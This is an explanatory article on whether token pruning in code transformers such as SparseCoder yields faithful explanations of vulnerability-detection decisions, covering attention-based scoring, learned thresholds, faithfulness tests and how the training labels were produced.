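# Token pruning as an explanation of code models: what retained tokens show and how to test it

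## What does it mean to explain a code model's decision by the tokens it keeps?

Token pruning reduces the computation a neural network needs for long inputs by discarding some of the tokens, the small pieces of text that the network works on. Engineers first developed it for ordinary language and then applied it to code models, which are neural networks that classify, summarise, search or write source code. Some researchers now also use it to explain a network's decision. They show the program with the discarded tokens struck out and offer the remaining tokens as the explanation. Yang, Jakubowsk and colleagues (2023) did this in *SparseCoder* for a network that flags C and C++ functions likely to contain a security flaw, and they count the display as a gain in interpretability.

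Whether a display of the kept tokens explains anything depends on how the reader interprets it. Understanding the possible interpretations requires a rough idea of how the network gets from code to an answer.

### From a line of C to a label

Take one line of C:

`strcpy(buffer, argv[1]);`

The `strcpy` function copies the text that the user typed on the command line, `argv[1]`, into a stretch of memory named `buffer`, without checking how long the text is. If `buffer` has room for ten characters and the user types fifty, the surplus overwrites whatever lies next in memory. This is a buffer overflow, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program.

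Before a network can process the line, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens: `strcpy`, `(`, `buffer`, `,`, `argv`, `[`, `1`, `]`, `)` and `;`. Many tokenisers would also split `strcpy` into `str` and `cpy`. The tokeniser also puts a classification token, written CLS, at the front. This token does not represent any code.

Most code models of this kind are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, then revises all the lists together in each layer. A position's list after a given layer is called its hidden vector. Many code models follow the design of BERT, a language model whose standard version has 12 layers and hidden vectors of 768 numbers (Goyal, Choudhury et al., 2020, *PoWER-BERT*).

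The revising works by attention, which is a weighted average. For each position, a layer computes one weight for every position in the input. No weight is negative, and together they sum to 1. The layer then forms

zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is the weight on position j when the layer updates position i, and vⱼ is a transformed copy of the hidden vector at j. Suppose that for `buffer` the weights are 0.5 on `strcpy`, 0.2 on `argv`, 0.2 on `buffer` itself and 0.1 spread over everything else. Half of the average that goes into the `buffer` position then comes from `strcpy`. The layer adds this average to the vector already there and passes the sum through a small further network. In practice each layer computes several such averages side by side, 12 in standard BERT, with different weights in each. After even one layer, the vector at the `buffer` position carries information about its neighbours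 as well as about `buffer`.

The model processes the CLS position like any other. After the last layer, a small classifier computes the label from the CLS vector alone. Anything that influences the label must therefore reach the CLS vector, and attention is the only way content moves between positions.

### Why a developer wants more than the label

In vulnerability detection, the main task here, a model takes a function as input and labels it vulnerable or not vulnerable. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, examined seven neural detectors that all make this yes-or-no classification, although some classify slices of a program instead of whole functions. For SparseCoder, a function counts as vulnerable if it contains a known weakness from at least one of five groups. The training label applies to the whole function and does not identify the faulty line.

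A developer who receives only the label therefore has to search the whole function, with no easy way to tell a real flaw from a false alarm. Only about 30% of the functions that SparseCoder flagged in testing were labeled vulnerable. In *Closing the Gap*, Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024) asked 17 professional developers at Microsoft to run a detector on projects they owned. The detector combined CodeBERT, a transformer pre-trained on program code and English, with a language model that filtered its alerts. On a benchmark, 80% of its alerts had been correct. On the developers' own code, it raised so many false alarms that the researchers judged such tools not yet practical.

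Knowing the reason for a warning helps people act on it. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers tend to dismiss a warning when they cannot tell why a tool raised it, whether it is real or how to fix it. In the experiment, 24 participants used two versions of a tool that explains such warnings. The odds of a correct fix were 2.6 times higher with the version that tied each explanation to the project's code and to the rule behind the warning. Trust did not rise, and participants said in interviews that they relied on their own reading of the code and valued the explanation for taking them to the right place quickly. But those warnings came from a conventional analyser, which applies written rules that an explanation can cite. A neural detector has no such rules, so someone has to work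 out its reasons from the computation.

Researchers want explanations partly because a model can give the right answer for the wrong reasons. *Explaining Transformer-based Code Models* (Haji Mohammadkhani, Tantithamthavorn and Hemmati, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a model that correctly describes a piece of Python as a bubble sort, but does so from the indentation and brackets rather than from what the code does. Checking only the answer would not reveal this. The survey *AI-Based Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that only a handful of the studies it reviewed addressed interpretability. A detector is therefore attractive if the method that speeds it up also explains its decisions.

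### Two places to remove tokens

Pruning saves computation because attention computes a weight from every position to every position, including itself, so the number of weights grows with the square of the input length. The line of C above has 11 tokens including CLS, so it needs 11 × 11 = 121 weights for each average in each layer, while a function of 1,000 tokens needs a million.

A model can prune tokens between its layers. In an example from Goyal and colleagues, an input of 128 positions shrinks to 80 in the first layer, 73 in the second and 3 in the last. Their method made BERT up to 4.5 times faster while reducing accuracy by less than one percentage point. *Learned Token Pruning for Transformers* (Kim, Gholami and colleagues, 2021) replaced these fixed counts with a threshold for each layer, learned in training, so that the number of tokens kept varies with the input. SparseCoder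 uses this method. To show which tokens it keeps, Yang and colleagues map the positions that remain in the last layer back to the source text and strike out the rest.

Pruning can also happen before the program enters the network. *Diet Code Is Healthy* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) deletes tokens and whole statements from a program and gives CodeBERT only the shortened version, which reduced computation by about 40% with comparable results. *LEANCODE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) refined how to choose what to delete. With half of the tokens removed, performance at finding code to match a description fell by at most 5.48%.

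What a pruned token explains depends on when the method removes it. If a method deletes `argv` before the network runs, the network never processes it. If the method removes `argv` after the sixth layer, the token has already contributed to six rounds of averaging, and the remaining tokens' vectors may contain some of its content. A display that strikes through pruned tokens doesn't show this difference.

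All of these methods began as ways to save computation, so their designers only needed accuracy to hold up on average over thousands of inputs. A developer who uses the retained tokens as an explanation needs it to be right about the particular function they are looking at.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which are easy to confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. A display of tokens is faithful if the tokens it shows are the ones the prediction depends on.

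Their example of one quality without the other is a fictional system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn which answers to trust, because the highlights look sensible next to correct answers and odd next to mistakes. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer. A code model's explanations could work the same way, highlighting names like `strcpy` and `buffer` when the model is correct and brackets and semicolons when it is wrong.

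So people cannot conclude that an explanation is faithful because it seems sensible or even useful. Jacovi and Goldberg add that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assesses explanation methods for language models by the same two qualities. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness to the user as a third quality and warns that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence in a model's output.

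Pruning is part of the model's own computation, unlike a highlight computed afterward, which may be wrong about the model. A display of retained tokens therefore accurately records which positions survived to the last layer. Whether survival is associated with influence on the label is a separate question that only evidence can settle. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly warn that calling a model inherently interpretable is a claim that needs the same tests as any other explanation. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since every explanation simplifies. A retained-token display could be faithful enough to be useful for some detectors or kinds of input and misleading for others.

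### Three readings of a display

In another paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg list the claims that people may read into highlighted text. Among them are that the highlighted text is sufficient for the decision and that it includes all the information behind the decision. Code adds a further possibility, because a security flaw has a location. A reader may therefore take a retained-token display in at least three ways:

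- *The sufficiency reading:* the kept tokens are enough for the prediction. Given those tokens alone, the model would output the same label.
- *The irrelevance reading:* the struck-out tokens did not matter. Other code in their place would have left the label the same.
- *The location reading:* the kept tokens are where the flaw is.

A developer who sees a function pruned to its `strcpy` line will probably believe all three claims, but each can be true when the others are false.

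Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system in which the kept text is sufficient but the discarded text still matters. A selector picks words from a film review, and a classifier uses only those words to predict whether the review is positive or negative. The reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector passes on the word "disappointed", and the classifier predicts "negative". But the selector chose that word only because it had learned a correlation between "Iran" and negative reviews. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" changes the prediction to positive. The irrelevance reading is therefore false even though the sufficiency reading is true and the classifier never received the word "Iran".

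The irrelevance reading can also hold when the kept tokens alone would not produce the same label. Suppose a detector flags every function longer than 300 tokens as vulnerable, whatever the code does. Length would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset without being the property that the label stands for. If the display keeps 20 tokens of a flagged function, replacing all the others with different code of the same length would not change the label, so the irrelevance reading holds. But if the detector received only the 20 kept tokens, it would output "not vulnerable" because the input would be too short.

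The location reading can be true or false independently of the other two because a detector's prediction need not depend on the flaw. Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, tested this on five vulnerability detectors by editing flawed programs. Some edits removed the flaw, so a detector that relied on it should have changed its answer. After about 84% of these edits, the detectors still labelled the code vulnerable. An accurate explanation of such a prediction would have to point to something other than the flaw. The kept tokens might suffice for the label, and the struck-out ones might be irrelevant to it, even if the flaw is among those struck out. The `strcpy` line might also be kept in a function that the detector flagged because of a variable name elsewhere. The location reading would then be true but would not explain the detector's answer.

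Cheng and colleagues measured a gap of this kind with explanation methods other than pruning. For one pairing of detector and method, the explanations scored 74% to 92% on fidelity, a common measure of how accurately an explanation reflects the model, but covered 7% to 64% of the lines that trigger the flaw.

The readings also need different evidence. The location reading can be checked by comparing the kept tokens with a flaw someone has already identified in the code. Checking the other two requires changing the input and running the model again, and knowing where the flaw lies does not help. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly exclude human-made answer keys from tests of faithfulness, because a faithful explanation should show how a model reached a wrong prediction just as well as a right one.

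## How does a pruned model decide which tokens to keep?

In each layer, a pruned model gives every token an importance score and removes the tokens that score below a cut-off. The score comes from attention weights that the layer has already computed, so ranking the tokens adds little computation. The tokens a developer sees in a retained-token display depend on how the method calculates the score and where it sets the cut-off.

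### Scoring tokens by the attention they receive

The attention weights aᵢⱼ form a grid, with a row for each position i that the layer updates and a column for each position j that it draws on. Each row sums to 1, but a column can sum to more or less. The column's total measures how heavily the layer draws on position j across all the positions it updates.

Goyal and colleagues use this column total as the score in PoWER-BERT. A layer has one such grid for each of its parallel averages, or "attention heads", and the method adds up the totals from all of them:

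Sig(j) = Σₕ Σᵢ aᵢⱼ⁽ʰ⁾

where h runs over the heads.

For example, a layer with a single head might compute the following weights for four tokens from the `strcpy` line. The numbers are invented.

| Position the layer updates | `strcpy` | `buffer` | `argv` | `;` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `strcpy` | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| `buffer` | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| `argv` | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| `;` | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
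| **Column total** | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| **Column mean** | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The semicolon scores highest, although it has nothing to do with the buffer overflow. Over a third of its total comes from its own row. `argv`, which carries the attacker's input, scores lowest. The formula measures only how much the layer uses the vector at a token's position, not what the token means in C.

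Goyal and colleagues show two film-review sentences in which the first layer removed stop words and punctuation. They also report a test in which higher-scoring tokens had more influence on the label. But the formula doesn't guarantee either result for code.

### Keeping a fixed number of tokens

PoWER-BERT keeps a set number of the highest-scoring tokens. The full schedule for the 128-position example is 80, 73, 70, 50, 50, 40, 33, 27, 20, 15, 13 and 3. The method always keeps the CLS vector, so only two of the three vectors left at the end belong to ordinary tokens. In the four-token example, keeping three tokens would remove `argv`, and keeping two would remove `buffer` as well.

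The model removes `argv` just after the layer computes its averages. By then the layer has mixed some of `argv` into the other three positions, with weights of 0.1 to 0.2.

The model learns from data how many token vectors to keep in each layer. Goyal and colleagues start with a model already trained for the task and insert a temporary step into each layer. This step sorts the tokens by score and multiplies each token's vector by an adjustable number assigned to its rank. Every number starts at 1, which leaves the vector unchanged, and can fall as low as 0. Training then minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the sum of these numbers, with a heavier penalty in later layers. Each layer's sum, rounded up, sets how many vectors it will keep, so a layer with a sum of 69.4 will keep 70. Finally, they replace the temporary step with outright removal and train the model again.

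The same schedule then applies to every input in the dataset. For RTE, a dataset of sentence pairs padded to 256 positions, the first layer keeps 153 vectors and the last keeps 5. The 12 layers process 868 vectors in total instead of 3,072. Because the schedule is fixed, the number of retained tokens is useless as an explanation. A display built on the first schedule would show two ordinary tokens whether the label depended on one token or on thirty.

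### Learning a cut-off instead

Keeping a fixed number of tokens can remove too much from a long input and too little from a short one. Kim and colleagues designed Learned Token Pruning to avoid this by using a threshold for each layer. Sorting scores to find the highest ones is also slow. On inputs of 1,024 tokens, it took up to 33 times as long as comparing each score with a threshold.

The score is the same column total, divided by the number of heads H and the number of positions n:

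s(j) = (1 / Hn) Σₕ Σᵢ aᵢⱼ⁽ʰ⁾

Within a layer, this score ranks tokens exactly as PoWER-BERT does, but on a different scale. Each layer l has its own threshold θₗ and keeps token j if sₗ(j) > θₗ. With a threshold of 0.18, the layer in the example removes `argv` and keeps the other three tokens. The next layer spreads its attention over three tokens instead of four, so the average score rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

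Good thresholds are hard to find. Training a neural network involves estimating how the error would change if each number in the model moved slightly, then moving that number in the direction that reduces the error. A strict cut-off gives no such estimate. In the example, raising the threshold from 0.18 to 0.19 changes nothing because no score lies between them, but raising it past 0.20 suddenly removes `buffer`.

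During training, Kim and colleagues therefore replace the strict rule with a gradual one, called a soft mask:

m(j) = σ((s(j) − θ) / T), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The layer multiplies each token's output vector by m(j), which lies between 0 and 1. The temperature T controls how sharply m(j) rises as a token's score crosses the threshold. With a threshold of 0.01 and a temperature of 0.001, a token that scores 0.012 keeps 88% of its vector, one that scores exactly 0.01 keeps half, and one that scores 0.005 keeps less than 1%. Moving the threshold noticeably changes m(j) only for tokens that score near it, so those tokens determine where the threshold settles.

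Training minimises

task error + λ × (1/L) Σₗ Σⱼ mₗ(j)

where L is the number of layers. The second term is the penalty for keeping tokens, and λ sets its strength. Kim and colleagues varied λ from 0.001 to 0.4 to obtain models that prune more or less.

The full procedure has three steps. The researchers start with a model already trained for the task and first train its weights and the thresholds together under the soft mask. They then fix the thresholds and replace the soft mask with a hard one, which is 1 for tokens above the threshold and 0 for the rest. Last, they fine-tune the weights under the hard mask so that the model adjusts to the missing tokens.

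Kim and colleagues compared learned thresholds with a simpler approach in which a person sets the final layer's threshold, θ, and the thresholds rise linearly to it, so that layer l of L has the threshold θₗ = θ × l/L. The hand-set thresholds gave decent results, but the learned ones were more accurate for the same amount of computation.

### What training rewards

The training objective combines a task error, which falls when the model predicts more labels correctly, with a penalty that falls when fewer tokens remain. Keeping a bracket adds as much to the penalty as keeping `strcpy`. Neither term measures how well the retained tokens explain the prediction. The objective doesn't compare them with the location of the flaw or test whether changing a removed token would change the label.

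The penalty is also the only reason the model prunes. In *Learned Thresholds Token Merging and Pruning for Vision Transformers*, Bonnaerens and Dambre (2023) apply a similar method to image models, whose tokens are small patches of a picture. They point out that without a penalty the thresholds would drop to zero, because the most accurate model uses all of its input. Training can therefore remove useful tokens if the reduction in the penalty outweighs the average loss of accuracy. This counts against the irrelevance reading of a display, which holds that the struck-out tokens did not matter. A removed token may well have mattered, but a threshold low enough to keep it would not have improved accuracy enough across the training set to justify the added penalty.

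The thresholds also give training little control over individual tokens, because a 12-layer model has only 12 of them and applies the same 12 to every function. The ranking comes from the attention weights, which the model learns because they help it predict labels. A high rank shows that attending to a position was useful to the model, perhaps because of the token itself or because the position collects information from other tokens.

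Accuracy alone is weak evidence that a method chose the right tokens, because models can do nearly as well with quite different choices. Goyal and colleagues kept the number of tokens per layer fixed and changed only how they selected them. On a dataset of film-review sentences, selecting by attention gave 88.3% accuracy and selecting positions at random gave 85.7%. Many of these sentences are short, so some of the positions discarded at random are only padding, and losing them does no harm. For sentences longer than 16 tokens, the gap widened from 2.6 to 4 percentage points. The attention score therefore carries useful information, but a model still gets most answers right when positions are selected at random.

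A newer method for code models, ALPINE, even removes the highest-scoring tokens. Saad, Hernández López and colleagues (2024), in *An Adaptive Language-Agnostic Pruning Method for Greener Language Models for Code*, compute the column mean as Kim and colleagues do, but keep only tokens whose scores lie close to the average for that input. The range is

μ − ασ ≤ s(j) ≤ μ + ασ

where μ is the mean of the scores, σ here is their standard deviation and α sets the width. They leave CLS and the marker at the end of the input out of this calculation, because those two usually receive the most attention and would distort the average.

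In the four-token example, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.094. With α = 1, the range is about 0.156 to 0.344, so ALPINE would keep `strcpy` and `buffer` and remove `argv` and the semicolon. A threshold of 0.18 keeps the semicolon, and PoWER-BERT would rank it first.

Across two tasks and three code models, ALPINE preserved about 98% of the original performance on average. By default, it merges the removed tokens into a single vector, so part of their content remains. When Saad and colleagues discarded these tokens completely, performance fell by only another 0.77% on average. One method keeps the highest-scoring tokens and another removes them, yet both produce accurate models. The two methods would retain different parts of the same function, so a developer who treats the retained tokens as the reasons for a decision would get different reasons from each.

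### How SparseCoder scores tokens

SparseCoder, which Yang and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2025, combines Learned Token Pruning with sliding-window attention, in which each layer updates most tokens using only their near neighbours. This reduces computation because there are fewer attention weights to calculate. Special tokens such as CLS use global attention instead, exchanging information with every position. The model accepts functions of up to 1,024 tokens.

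Local attention changes how the model adds up the scores. Suppose a function has ten tokens and each can attend only to itself and two neighbours on either side. A full grid would have 100 entries, more than half of them empty. Yang and colleagues instead store ten rows of five, with a column for each relative position: two back, one back, the token itself, one ahead and two ahead. The weights on the fifth token, which would share a column in the full grid, now lie on a diagonal from "two ahead" in row 3 to "two back" in row 7. SparseCoder adds up each diagonal to get the local score, then adds the global attention to the scores of the special tokens.

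As a side effect, a token's position affects its score regardless of the code's content. If every token in the ten-token example spread its attention evenly over its window, the fifth token would have a total of 1.0. The first would have 0.78, because fewer tokens attend to it. The third would have 1.18, because it receives larger shares from the tokens near the edge, which divide their attention among fewer neighbours.

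The handling of global attention may matter more. The weights in the CLS row are the most direct route from a token to the label. Yang and colleagues describe adding global attention to the scores of the special tokens and calculating the scores of ordinary tokens from the local diagonals. If the code follows that description, CLS could attend heavily to a distant `strcpy` without raising that token's score.

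### Are SparseCoder's thresholds learned?

Yang and colleagues give two accounts of how they set the thresholds. In explaining the method, they write that training adjusts each layer's threshold, as in Learned Token Pruning. In reporting the results, they write that they compared several settings, chose 0.01 for the final layer (layer 12) and scaled the other thresholds linearly. This gives 0.0025 at layer 3, 0.005 at layer 6 and 0.0075 at layer 9.

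These values match the straight-line rule that Kim and colleagues use for hand-set thresholds. However, they also use such a line as the starting point for learned thresholds, and for their sentence-level tasks that line also ends at 0.01. The published numbers could therefore be the thresholds that SparseCoder uses or only their starting values, and Yang and colleagues report no learned values that would show which. It is safest to say that a person set the published thresholds and that training may have changed them afterwards.

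Yang and colleagues chose the final threshold to balance speed and accuracy, not to give the most faithful display. Raising or lowering it slightly would change how many tokens are removed from the same function, with higher values removing more.

### Why long functions keep a smaller share of their tokens

A threshold that keeps a token in a short function can prune it in a long one. Under the formula of Kim and colleagues, the scores in a layer always sum to 1, so the average score falls as the number of tokens grows. Each of the n rows in a head's grid sums to 1, so the whole grid sums to n. Dividing by n and averaging over the heads gives 1.

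The tokens in a layer are therefore competing for a fixed total. If 100 tokens each scored above 0.01, their scores would sum to more than 1, which is impossible. At most 99 tokens can survive the last layer, however long the function is. The same reasoning gives a limit for every layer:

| Layer | Threshold | Most tokens an 80-token function can keep | Most tokens a 1,000-token function can keep |
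|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0025 | 80 | 399 |
| 6 | 0.005 | 80 | 199 |
| 9 | 0.0075 | 80 | 133 |
| 12 | 0.01 | 80 | 99 |

The average score in an 80-token function is 1/80, or 0.0125, which is above every threshold, but in a 1,000-token function it starts at 0.001, a tenth of the final threshold. The threshold at layer 2 is about 0.0017, so a token with the average score is pruned there unless the first layer has removed more than 400 tokens. As tokens are removed, the scores of those left rise and pruning slows, but no more than 99 tokens can remain at the end.

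A token that receives 1.2 times the average attention scores 0.015 in the short function and passes every layer if that ratio holds. In the long function, the same ratio gives a score of 0.0012, and the token fails at layer 2 unless the first layer has removed about 280 other tokens. Adding several hundred tokens of harmless code could therefore remove a dangerous line from the display.

The limits are tighter still if special tokens receive much of the attention. If CLS and the end marker receive half of it, the ordinary tokens share a total of 0.5, and at most 49 of them can exceed 0.01. Even in the 80-token function, the average ordinary token would fall below the final threshold.

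The arithmetic of pruning would reduce 1,000 tokens to fewer than 100 even if the model's attention were spread almost evenly. A developer who sees only 60 tokens displayed could therefore easily misread the result as a sign that the model focused on one small part of the code.

Kim and colleagues tested their method on inputs longer than those in training by training a model on the shorter half of a question-answering dataset and testing it on the longest quarter, where inputs had more than 61 tokens. The model used 56% of the computation of an unpruned model, the same as on short inputs, so it did not prune the longer ones more heavily. On a second dataset, the figure rose from 55% to 58%. These results are evidence against a strong effect of length among sentences. But most of those inputs had fewer than 100 tokens, so the limit of 99 rarely applied. By comparison, 24% of the functions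 in SparseCoder's data have more than 512 tokens.

The researchers also used a lower starting value, 0.003, for a task with longer passages. They do not give a reason, but the lower value raises the limit from 99 tokens to 333. ALPINE largely avoids the problem because its range moves with the mean and spread of the scores in each function.

SparseCoder may have this problem, depending on whether its code divides column totals by n. An illustration in the paper uses undivided totals and a threshold of 0.5. Undivided totals average 1 in a function of any length, so a token would survive if it received more than half the average attention, regardless of the function's length. But on that scale, a threshold of 0.01 would remove only tokens that receive less than a hundredth of the average. The two thresholds make sense on different scales, and Yang and colleagues do not state which scale the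 experiments used.

SparseCoder pads shorter functions to 1,024 positions, which may also affect how many tokens it prunes. If its implementation ignores the padding rows but still divides by 1,024 when averaging scores, the average is about 0.001 for every function, and short functions lose as large a share of their tokens as long ones.

Pruning cut SparseCoder's running time to less than a third, but that doesn't show that it removes a lot of code. About three quarters of the functions fill half of the 1,024 positions or less, so dropping the padding would by itself save much of that time. Kim and colleagues warn about this in earlier work on pruning. On one dataset, they note, removing padding alone would make a model roughly 2.5 times faster.

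### When a pruned token stays in the computation

A token below the threshold may stay in the computation, depending on how the software implements pruning. Bonnaerens and Dambre examined the code for Learned Token Pruning and found that it multiplies the token's vector by zero and leaves the position in place. This differs from removal because later steps in the layer add constants to every vector, so the zeros do not stay zero, and because a vector of zeros can still receive attention.

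A zeroed token still receives attention weight because of how a layer calculates its weights. The layer computes a raw match score between two positions, raises e to that score, and divides by the total for the row. Suppose two kept tokens have raw scores of 2 and 1, and a zeroed token has a raw score of 0. Because e⁰ is 1, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the software had removed the third token, the other two would have had weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. Bonnaerens and Dambre avoid this by applying the mask inside the attention calculation, which gives the same weights as removing the token.

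Saad and colleagues raise the same objection and add that the code does not mask tokens during evaluation, so the reported accuracy may come from a model that still processes the full input. Kim and colleagues write that they removed the pruned tokens completely when they measured speed on real hardware. Both statements can be true if Kim and colleagues used different code to measure accuracy and speed.

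Yang and colleagues built SparseCoder by modifying this code, so it may have inherited the problem. Its shorter running time suggests that it does drop some positions, since multiplying by zero saves no time on ordinary hardware. However, those positions could be mostly padding. A line through a token in the display shows that its score fell below a threshold, but a developer would have to check the code to know whether the later layers ran without it.

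## If the dangerous line is left standing, has the model found the flaw?

Yang and colleagues ask four research questions about SparseCoder. Three are about how much code it can process, how fast it runs and how its settings affect the results. The fourth is whether token pruning can make transformers more interpretable, and they answer it with one demonstration.

### One program with lines through it

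The demonstration is a dozen-line C program built around the call `strcpy(buffer, argv[1]);`. The program reserves ten characters for `buffer` and stops with a usage message if the user typed nothing after the program's name. Otherwise it copies the user's text into `buffer` and prints it. C ends every string with a marker that takes up one character, so any text longer than nine characters overflows `buffer`.

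The display strikes out every token that SparseCoder has pruned by the end of its twelfth and last layer, and the line that causes the overflow is in red. Yang and colleagues describe the struck-out code as trivial and write that the model ignored it. They say the overflow is easier to see with that code struck out. They conclude that the display helps developers find the segments that may cause bugs, whereas a plain detector gives only a yes or no.

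The pruning mask can only keep or remove a token, so it cannot have produced the red, and nothing else in the published method would colour one surviving line. Yang and colleagues probably added the red themselves, knowing where the flaw was. A developer with an unfamiliar function would see the strikethroughs without the red, and every surviving token would look equally important.

The word "ignored" is also too strong, since every struck-out token went through at least one layer before its removal.

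One program chosen by the researchers cannot show how often the display marks a flaw. This one looks like a teaching example and begins with `#include` lines, while SparseCoder's dataset consists of single functions. Yang and colleagues do not report which label the model gave it. They did not change the struck-out code to see whether the label stayed the same, or compare the kept tokens with known flaws in other functions. In an earlier draft, they used almost the same passage and picture to address whether pruning could improve the model further. In the later version, they use them to address interpretability but offer no new evidence.

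### How good the detector is

The evidence for SparseCoder's efficiency is much better. Pruning halves the model's computation and lowers each of the main accuracy measures by less than one percentage point. SparseCoder is about four times faster than CodeBERT, RoBERTa and CodeT5, and accepts functions twice as long. The share of vulnerable functions it finds is 3.3 percentage points lower than CodeT5's, but that could be acceptable to someone who has to scan a large amount of code.

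The display depends on the detector's predictions, though, and only 29.56% of SparseCoder's warnings match a "vulnerable" label (its precision). This is partly because vulnerable functions are rare in the test set. Yang and colleagues balanced the training set by discarding safe functions at random, but left the test set as it was.

Their figures for the unpruned model, which are close to SparseCoder's, imply that about 65 of every 1,000 test functions are labelled vulnerable. The model flags about 51 of those 65 and about 118 of the other 935. A developer who opened a display for every warning would therefore look at about 170 functions, about 120 of which have no labelled flaw.

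Each of those 120 displays would also have some code struck out and some left standing, because pruning works the same way whether the verdict is right or wrong. Pruning also runs on the 830 or so functions that the model does not flag. If risky calls survive just as often in those functions, their survival cannot explain why the model flags one function and not another. Yang and colleagues do not show a display for an unflagged function, so readers cannot make this comparison from their demonstration.

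### What the labels mean

Even a correct warning may not mean that the model recognised a flaw, because of how the functions were labelled. The dataset comes from Russell and colleagues, who in 2018 gathered millions of C and C++ functions from the Debian operating system, GitHub and a synthetic test suite. They removed near-duplicates, leaving 10.8% of the functions, and then had to decide which of these were vulnerable.

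Running the code to look for faults was too slow, at nearly a day for 400 functions. Relying on programmers' notes about their fixes gave unreliable labels that people would have had to check. Russell and colleagues instead used three static analysers, which are tools that examine source code without running it:

- *Clang* looks for a wide range of problems, including matters of style and syntax.
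- *Cppcheck* reports the line, the severity and the type of weakness for each warning.
- *Flawfinder* searches the text for patterns associated with known weaknesses, ignoring comments and quoted strings.

They combined the warnings and dropped the irrelevant ones. "Vulnerable" in this dataset therefore means that at least one tool raised a relevant warning. Buffer overflows are the largest of the five groups, with 38.2% of the labels.

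Flawfinder's list of risky functions includes `strcpy`. Suppose a programmer repairs the demonstration program by checking the length first:

`if (strlen(argv[1]) < sizeof(buffer)) strcpy(buffer, argv[1]);`

The copy is now safe, but the code still contains a call to `strcpy`, and a tool that matches text patterns may still raise a warning. If such warnings are common in the training data, a model can learn to label code containing `strcpy` as vulnerable without comparing the length of the copied text with the size of the buffer. The test would not expose this, because its labels come from the same three tools, so a model that reproduced Flawfinder's false alarms would score higher.

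The display also would not show whether a model matches the word `strcpy` or checks the length, because either kind of model could keep that line. It is unknown how much of SparseCoder's performance comes from matching words. Clang and Cppcheck do more than match text, so other patterns probably help a model predict their labels too.

### Two failures that can produce the same display

A display that keeps the `strcpy` line can mislead a developer in two ways. In the first, the display faithfully shows that the model flagged the function because of the word `strcpy`, but the developer wrongly assumes that the model also checked the buffer. In the second, the display is unfaithful but happens to mark the right line. For example, the model flags the function because it contains a variable called `argc`, while the `strcpy` tokens survive pruning because they receive a lot of attention.

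Editing the program can distinguish these cases. The table shows how three imaginary detectors would label the program after each edit. All three label the original program vulnerable and could produce the same display.

| Edit | Detector that checks the length | Detector that matches `strcpy` | Detector that matches `argc` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a length check before the copy | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
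| Replace `strcpy` with a loop that overflows in the same way | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Rename `argc` | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |

If the model matches `strcpy`, its developers need better labels or training data, and replacing the display would not help. If it matches `argc`, they need better training data and a different display, because the current one hides the problem.

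In the experiment by Das and colleagues, detectors usually kept their verdict after an edit had removed the flaw, which is evidence that models often fail in this way. The experiment did not use retained-token displays, so it does not show whether such a display would have revealed what the detectors relied on.

### Do detectors rely on the flawed lines?

*Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?* (Steenhoek, Sharmin and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how far the code that influences a detector overlaps with the code that causes the flaw. The paper describes three hypothetical models that process a program with a ten-character buffer, a harmless print statement and an access beyond the end of the buffer. The weakest model flags the program because of the print statement. A better one detects the buffer and the access to it, but cannot determine whether the access is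 within bounds. The best one tracks the buffer's size and checks each access against it.

To see which of these real detectors resemble, Steenhoek and colleagues trained four code models, including CodeBERT and CodeT5, on four datasets of C and C++ functions. They used three methods to identify the tokens that mattered most to each model. One used attribution tools, which estimate how much each token contributed to the output, and the other two analysed the model's attention. They then compared those tokens with two kinds of code:

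- *Potentially vulnerable statements* are operations that can cause a flaw, such as calls to `strcpy`, array accesses and pointer operations. They can also be perfectly safe.
- *Buggy paths* are the sequences of statements that lead to a flaw, as reported by a static analyser called Infer. Only one of the four datasets included them.

The overlap is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. For most models, the overlap with potentially vulnerable statements was under 50%. For buggy paths, the median overlap was under 7%, even though Infer's reports had also determined the labels in that dataset, so learning those paths would have helped a model predict the labels.

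In the `strcpy` program, the copy is a potentially vulnerable statement. To detect the overflow, a model must also use the line that declares `buffer` with ten characters and the fact that no check comes before the copy. A display that leaves only the `strcpy` line matches the second hypothetical model at best.

Steenhoek and colleagues also found that the better-performing models overlapped more with the risky statements. Those models may have understood the flaws better, or they may have been better at spotting words that go with the label. In Big-Vul, a dataset built from publicly reported vulnerabilities, the researchers counted an average of 146 risky statements per vulnerable function and 50 per safe function, so a model could do fairly well there by counting them. Marking the risky statements in the input improved performance in 11 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, which suggests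 that the models had not been making full use of them.

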